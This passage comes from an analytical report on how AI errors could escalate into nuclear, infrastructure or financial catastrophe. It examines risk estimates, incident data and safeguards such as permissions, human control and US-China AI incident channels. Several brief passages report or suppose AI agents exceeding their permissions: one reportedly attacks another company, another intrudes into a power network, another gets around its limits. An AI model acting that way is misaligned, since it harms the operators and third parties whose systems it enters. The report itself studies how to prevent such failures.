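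Another method starts by assuming that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then updates it with the record. After n alarms without war, the average estimate of p is 1/(n + 2), or 17 per cent after four. Most of that figure comes from the starting assumption, which gives 50 per cent before any alarm. Someone who began with more confidence in the safeguards would get a much lower estimate from the same record.

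### Survivorship bias

People can study the record of false alarms only because they survived it. If 1,000 worlds each had four false alarms, and each alarm had a 50% chance of starting a war, about 63 worlds would avoid war. If war killed everyone, only those worlds would have historians, and all of them would find that no false alarm had ever led to war. They could therefore learn little about the danger from that record.

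This problem is smaller for the wars discussed here, because survivors would know that a war had happened. The absence of such a war since 1945 is therefore evidence that the annual risk is not very high, although it would be weaker evidence about a risk of extinction.

Secrecy also distorts the record. Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD had not released figures on false alarms since the mid-1980s. The famous alarms make the system look worse than it is if officers quickly dismissed hundreds of secret ones, but better than it is if a secret alarm came closer to war than any famous one did.

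### A model of nuclear war by mistake

A fault tree is a diagram of the failures that could lead to one outcome. Analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must occur together, and add the rates of separate routes that could each cause the outcome alone. Barrett and colleagues built one for a war in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. That belief could come from an ordinary false alarm or from a nuclear terrorist attack that looked like a strike by the other country. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain number from a plausible range.

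| When leaders might launch on a false alarm | Median chance per year | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm times or a crisis | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

These figures come from the preprint, which differs significantly from the published article. If the risk stayed constant for 50 years, the range in the first row would mean a total chance of war between 1 and 97 per cent, with 36 per cent at the median. This range is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it is too wide to establish how large the danger is.

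The model assumes that false alarms have remained as frequent as they were in the United States from 1977 to 1983, and that Russia's warning system works much like the American one. Its most likely rate of crises is one every 50 years, based on the Cuban missile crisis, and each crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. In the model, leaders need evidence from both satellites and radar before they consider launching in calm times, but from only one of the two in a crisis. The model also assumes that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis, which is probably too optimistic.

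The least reliable estimate is the chance that a leader would launch after a convincing false warning. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching, the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, and it ended peacefully. From that single case, the formula above gives an average probability of one in three, which is hardly more than a guess.

When false alarms are rarer, the model has fewer past cases in which officers stopped one, so its estimate of the chance that the next alarm will reach a leader goes up. If AI halved the number of false alarms, the modelled risk would therefore fall by less than half. This effect in the model is purely statistical, though officers might in fact trust rarer alarms more.

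Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give the ranges and trends more weight than any single value. They think some of their inputs are too high, but they also left out many ways the system could fail. The model does not include AI, although an analyst could add it by changing the false-alarm rate and the links between the sensors.

### What forecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey on nuclear risk, covering 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. One question was about a scenario close to the nuclear chain, an inadvertent detonation in which leaders launch because they mistakenly believe they are under attack.

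The median expert gave this a 1.3 per cent chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster 0.1 per cent. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The median from Barrett's model implies about 5 per cent over six years, even though the model covers only two countries.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from May and June. Its question about major harm covers any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

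| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Why it does not isolate a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent nuclear detonation by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.1% | The mistaken belief can have any cause |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% | Deliberate wars count |
| AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | Misuse counts, and the harm need not spread |

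Experts in the same survey also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2050. The median estimate was 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Experts therefore expect a serious AI disaster but think it would probably stay far below a global scale. Their answers don't show which barriers they expect to stop it from escalating.

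*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, reports much higher figures. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies take no further precautions. They put the risk from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 per cent. Answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey imply only about a 16 per cent chance of any major AI-driven event by 2031, even counting events that kill as few as 50 people.

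The studies asked different questions, which explains at least part of this gap. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy. They also used the mean answer, which a few very high answers could raise, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute used the median.

Combining the 18 risks into one probability also requires knowing how correlated they are. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if they all described the same event. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated and did not estimate a combined probability.

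No forecast here gives a separate estimate for any of the three chains with AI as the trigger, and none covers financial contagion separately. The way forecasters categorize disasters makes such estimates difficult. One forecaster in an exercise by the group Samotsvety (2024) was unsure whether a war caused by AI belonged under AI or under war. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes forecasting questions that count only disasters in which an AI system behaved unexpectedly and exclude those caused by human negligence, such as poor monitoring. Such negligence could play a part in all three chains.

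Experts also have no track record of predicting such events that would show how reliable their forecasts are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts of human-level AI and adds that the wording of a question can greatly change the answers. The forecasts are better evidence of how worried informed people are than of how often a local failure would escalate into a global catastrophe.

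### Can incident databases supply the trigger rate?

Public records of AI incidents are an unreliable source for the first number in the calculation because they mostly measure what people report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the report must then be picked up for the database and judged relevant. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, only 1 in 64 would enter the database. If more press attention raised one of those pass rates from 50 to 75 per cent, the number of recorded incidents would rise by half, even with no more failures.

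Daniel Atherton of the AI Incident Database told TIME that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise in the incidents it records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says this effect could reverse, because journalists may lose interest as AI failures become routine. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) says that databases overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. Military errors are even less likely to appear, so public databases are close to useless for judging how likely the nuclear chain is.

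A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of decisions an AI system made. If incidents double while use quadruples, the incident rate has halved. Databases seldom include this information, and they contain little about safety controls. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers 487 incidents involving AI agents, but for 390 of them the sources do not show whether safety controls worked. Companies rarely publicise cases where a control worked, so a failure rate for controls calculated from the other 97 incidents would probably be too high.

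Better data would come from the organisations that run the systems. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm, and argues that measuring the chance of failure requires either tests with known error rates or logs of failures that someone caught in time. Aviation has long collected confidential reports of near misses. For AI, better data is most likely to come from the infrastructure chain, because utilities already log how outages spread and could record which ones began with an AI system.

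### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Records cannot help with events that nobody has seen. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The first team would combine the estimates, publish them and write another scenario. Repeating the process would widen the range of disasters people have imagined and counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

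The model for this is an American government exercise on terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. No such attack had occurred, but the detail let insurers work out which nearby buildings and workers they covered.

Insurers commonly treat frequency and severity separately. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a cost of $5 trillion has an average cost of $5 billion a year. But an insurer would pay nothing in almost every year and could be ruined in the year the disaster happened, so Carpenter and colleagues want estimates of the whole range of losses, not only the average.

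The proposal is more convincing as a way to estimate severity than probability. The Atlanta exercise covered only losses, and an attack at that exact corner and minute has almost no chance of happening. A useful probability must cover a whole class of similar attacks, and the classes must not overlap, or analysts will count some disasters twice. Underwriters are used to pricing risks, but they have no more data on AI catastrophes than anyone else. Vivid scenarios could also mislead them, as the Poland invasion scenario misled forecasters, although keeping the scenario writers and underwriters independent should help.

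*Dark Speculation* offers a procedure and a mathematical model but does not measure the risk, and its two worked scenarios involve terrorists rather than accidents. The procedure could still suit these chains if the underwriters estimated the chance of each barrier failing, given that the earlier ones had failed. Exchanges and utilities could compare some of those estimates with their own records of trading halts and outages. For a leader's decision to launch, the only comparable record is a handful of false alarms that ended peacefully.

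## What could interrupt the chain?

A safeguard can be worth having even if nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Halving the number of triggers halves the risk, and so does halving the chance that one barrier fails, provided the change doesn't weaken the other barriers. Most of the evidence on what works comes from aviation, finance and the Cold War, because few safeguards have much of a record with AI.

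### Preventing the first mistake

Testing can catch a faulty AI system before anyone relies on it, especially if the developer releases it gradually. CrowdStrike checked its 2024 update, but the checking software had a flaw, and the company sent the update to all its customers at once. A trial on a small group would probably have spared most of the 8.5 million computers that crashed.

Tests are less useful for situations that nobody thought to include, which is a serious weakness in missile warning. Tests can also cause accidents. NORAD's November 1979 false alarm began with test software, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test.

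Restricting an agent's permissions limits the harm from mistakes that testing misses. Citigroup's controls did this in 2022 when they blocked more than half of a mistaken order. An AI agent might have read-only access to live systems and need a person's approval for any change it cannot undo.

People who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. The doctors were often right to override them, because many were irrelevant, but frequent irrelevant alerts make it easier to miss an important one. A capable agent may also find a way around its limits.

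The false report about the Chinese ship shows why officers should check AI-assisted intelligence before they use force. A rule could require agencies to label any report that AI helped write and to have a second analyst read the original documents and intercepts. American agencies similarly tightened their standards after the Iraq war. Before the 2003 invasion, officials had relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Since 2007, US standards have required analysts to describe how reliable their sources are.

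Such a rule would be weakest when officers were in a hurry, or when the second analyst simply asked another chatbot.

### Slowing the spread

The most direct way to give leaders more time is to abandon launch on warning. If a country waits for nuclear explosions before it responds, a false report of incoming missiles cannot trigger a launch. Britain has kept its missile submarines at several days' notice to fire since 1998. It can wait because an enemy would struggle to find a submarine at sea. The United States has such submarines too, but it also has land-based missiles that it could lose by waiting.

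In a crisis, rivals might abandon measures that slow a missile launch. If two rivals had removed the warheads from their missiles, the first to put them back would appear to be preparing an attack, and the other might rush to put its own back. Competition over AI also makes delay harder to accept. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that faster military systems push rivals to build their own, which leaves less time for human judgement. In the other two chains, trading halts and manual controls on power grids can give people more time to respond.

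Using several suppliers can keep one flaw from reaching everyone. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, crashed Windows machines but not Apple or Linux ones. But programs developed separately can still share mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, then ran every version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models from different companies show a similar pattern, so a buyer has to test whether a second model fails on different cases. Each extra supplier also adds software to maintain.

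Incident reporting lets one organisation learn from another's near miss. In 1974 the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States set up a confidential national reporting system for aviation in 1976.

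A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports could help other companies fix a shared flaw, but even a 24-hour deadline is too slow for a military alert, and the law wouldn't reveal most military errors. Companies may also conceal incidents that could lead to lawsuits, and a rule that covers every minor fault could bury the important reports.

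### Keeping humans in control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have said something similar, but the clearest public commitments come from the United States, Britain, France and China.

These commitments rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but they do much less to stop a president from launching because an AI system has given a false warning. Some cover more than others. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover missile warning and intelligence reports, whereas the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself.

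Presidents Trump and Xi apparently extended the principle to conventional forces when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

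The case of the Chinese ship shows that human involvement can guarantee little. People wrote the false report, sent it and planned the operation, so the boarding would have met Bessent's condition. The boarding might not even have counted as "major". The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 also made the final decision themselves, with about a minute to check the system's output.

Garcia writes that United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have still not settled what "meaningful human control" means. A useful definition would have to specify how much time a person has and what evidence they can see that doesn't come from the AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI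 error could start or escalate a war.

### A channel for AI incidents

Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first official US-China dialogue on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

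The US and China planned another exchange by the end of November, and the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that they had set it for 27 November. Bessent expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The channel could help if, for example, an American company's agent entered a Chinese power company's network. Washington could warn Beijing that the intrusion was unauthorised, name the affected systems and offer to help remove the agent. But at first, Washington might know only enough to tell Beijing that an investigation was under way. OpenAI took a week to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

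The governments have published few details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear what counts as an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

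Some of these questions were likely to be on the agenda for the November AI talks between China and the US. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. The commentary listed how to define a major risk, how soon to report an incident, what information to share and what the consequences of failing to report should be.

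Running the dialogue through trade talks also means that a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes new American export curbs and forecasts more tension before a trade truce expires in January.

Economic officials may also be the wrong people to handle a military emergency. If an AI agent disabled a warning satellite, whoever received the alert would need to reach military commanders within minutes. US and Chinese defence officials met separately in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

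### Red lines around nuclear systems

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have proposed more specific limits. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants an explicit ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He proposes a shared definition of human control so that the two countries don't use the same words for very different levels of autonomy.

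| Commitment or proposal | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaves out warnings and advice |
| US–China agreement, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | No public definition of an incident |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as described by Bessent | Major military operations | No written text |
| Sisson's red line | AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command and important infrastructure | No government endorsement |
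| Jiang's red lines and hotline | Nuclear use, attacks on nuclear command, critical infrastructure and military AI incidents | No government endorsement |

When The Straits Times reported the proposals in September, neither government had publicly endorsed them. A red line would help mainly by giving militaries a reason to keep their agents well away from nuclear networks, and to block access in the software rather than rely on telling the agents to stay out. It cannot by itself stop an agent that exceeds its instructions. Sisson's and Jiang's limits also concentrate on attacks, but an agent that was only spying could still crash a nuclear command server.

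Other international promises about military AI have similar weaknesses. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on its responsible use, but, as Garcia points out, a state that breaks it faces no penalty. In November 2024 a United Nations resolution on military AI received 165 votes in favour and two against. The vote shows broad agreement that the subject matters, but the resolution doesn't give anyone the power to inspect a military's software.

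### What the Cold War suggests

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), Erica Lonergan compares the US–China agreement with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. These are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. Lonergan, who co-wrote the 2019 article on cyber escalation discussed earlier (as Erica Borghard), thinks arms control is the wrong standard for judging the agreement. She acknowledges that the dialogue and channel have no means of enforcement or verification. They also wouldn't slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, which probably makes them easier to accept.

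The best-known Cold War measure is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's most important messages took almost 12 hours to reach Washington. The two countries set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet officers would not mistake the flight for American entry into the war.

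In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed not to point weapons at each other's ships as if to attack, and to meet regularly to discuss complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. The agreement had no penalties, but captains could see whether the other side was following it.

A rival country cannot observe an AI agent's permissions the way it can observe a ship's movements. A closer parallel is the 1994 promise by the United States and Russia to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other. Neither side could check the other's computers, and crews could restore the targets within minutes. The promise may have improved relations, but it added almost no delay to a launch. Lonergan herself cautions that AI and today's rivalry create new problems for confidence-building as well as new opportunities.

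### Would anyone answer?

Communication between Washington and Beijing has often failed during crises. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Bill Clinton tried to phone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take his call for about a week. In August 2022, China suspended a hotline after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused calls about a suspected spy balloon that the United States shot down. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News.

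The China scholar Carla Freeman writes that this is because Chinese officials won't talk to their American counterparts until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer", as The Straits Times reports. To avoid that delay, the leadership would have to authorise a duty officer in advance to confirm an incident and share basic facts, since a better phone line would not speed up its decision.

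A message can also fail to reach the people who need it. Norway had told Russia about its 1995 research rocket weeks before the launch, but the notice never reached the officers watching the radar.

Even if a message arrives, the government receiving it may not believe it, because an attacker could also claim an accident. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the government thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. The other side would claim an accident 90 per cent of the time if the intrusion were accidental, and 60 per cent of the time if it were deliberate.

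| Response from the other side | Chance that the intrusion was deliberate |
|---|---|
| No message yet expected | 50% |
| It claims an accident | 40% |
| It sends logs that an attacker could fake only 5% of the time | About 5% |
| It stays silent | 80% |

The third row assumes that an innocent government would send its logs 90 per cent of the time. Evidence therefore matters far more than a denial, and the two sides would need to agree beforehand on what they could share without revealing military secrets. The last row shows that a channel could make a crisis worse if one side treats an unanswered call as a sign of guilt when the other is only waiting for its leaders.

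There is still a good case for a weak channel. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considers an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" because without one, it is unclear how either country could assure the other that an agent's intrusion was not an attack. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", so the alternative to a weak channel may be no channel at all.

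Governments have days to respond to most intrusions, so even a slow answer over a hotline could prevent a sanction or a retaliatory cyberattack. During a missile alert, however, a reply that takes days is useless. Regular meetings could help more than the hotline, because officials would learn whom to call and which explanations the other side would believe.

The channel also does not address mistakes between the United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals. On 19 November, China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Such talks could cover AI in warning systems, but the promise is too general to count as a barrier yet.

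### When a safeguard causes harm

Adding a safeguard also adds something that can break. In 1966, part of a safety device came loose inside the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit. Engineers had added the device late in the design to spread out molten fuel in an accident. The loose piece blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

CrowdStrike's product was itself a safeguard, and it could crash so many computers because it had deep access to each of them. An AI monitor could cause similar trouble if it had the power to shut down the system it was watching. Operators can reduce this danger by allowing a monitor only to raise an alarm, but then a person has to respond in time.

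Safeguards can also encourage people to take more risks. In an experiment in Munich in the 1980s, a taxi company fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes. Those taxis had about as many accidents as the others, apparently because their drivers drove more aggressively. A military that trusted its incident channel might likewise let its agents operate closer to a rival's networks. Better brakes and channels can still be useful, but their benefit in practice may be smaller than tests suggest.

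An impostor could use a trusted channel to start a crisis. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. AI can now imitate voices convincingly, so an incident channel needs a way to verify who is speaking. If that check relied on the same network as the government's other communications, one outage could disable both the check and those communications.

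Removing a dangerous connection avoids many of these problems. If an agent has no route to a nuclear command server, no monitor is needed to keep it out. The military would lose some speed or information without the connection.

### Limiting the damage

Once a cascade has begun, emergency communications can stop people's reactions from making it worse. After the Rogers outage in 2022, Canada's main phone companies agreed to help one another in emergencies, including by letting each other's customers use their networks where possible. That would help if one company failed, but not if a long blackout shut down all their networks. Battery-powered radios are simpler and can receive official instructions when mobile networks are down.

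A fast warning helps only if it is correct. On 13 January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook an exercise for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because they had not prepared one. Emergency services need a tested way to withdraw false alerts as well as issue true ones, especially if AI helps write or send them.

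Household supplies cover the first days of an outage. Sweden advises people to prepare to manage for a week without outside help, which is far longer than the Iberian blackout lasted. A week's supplies reduce panic buying and let emergency crews concentrate on hospitals and people who cannot look after themselves, but they wouldn't sustain a city through a months-long outage.

Food reserves matter most after a war. The world usually holds grain stocks equal to about 30 per cent of a year's use. These could fill the gap for about four years if a nuclear war cut harvests by 7 per cent, as in the smallest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, but for only about four months if harvests fell by 90 per cent. Both estimates are generous, because some of the grain is already on its way to mills and shops, and China holds around half of the total.

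Reserves can also lower food prices before they are used. During the rice crisis of 2008, prices fell after Japan signalled that it would release some of its imported rice, before it had shipped any. But if a government waits until a crisis to build its reserves, its purchases raise prices for everyone else. After a nuclear war, four months of grain would keep people alive only if governments shared it and used the time to find other food.
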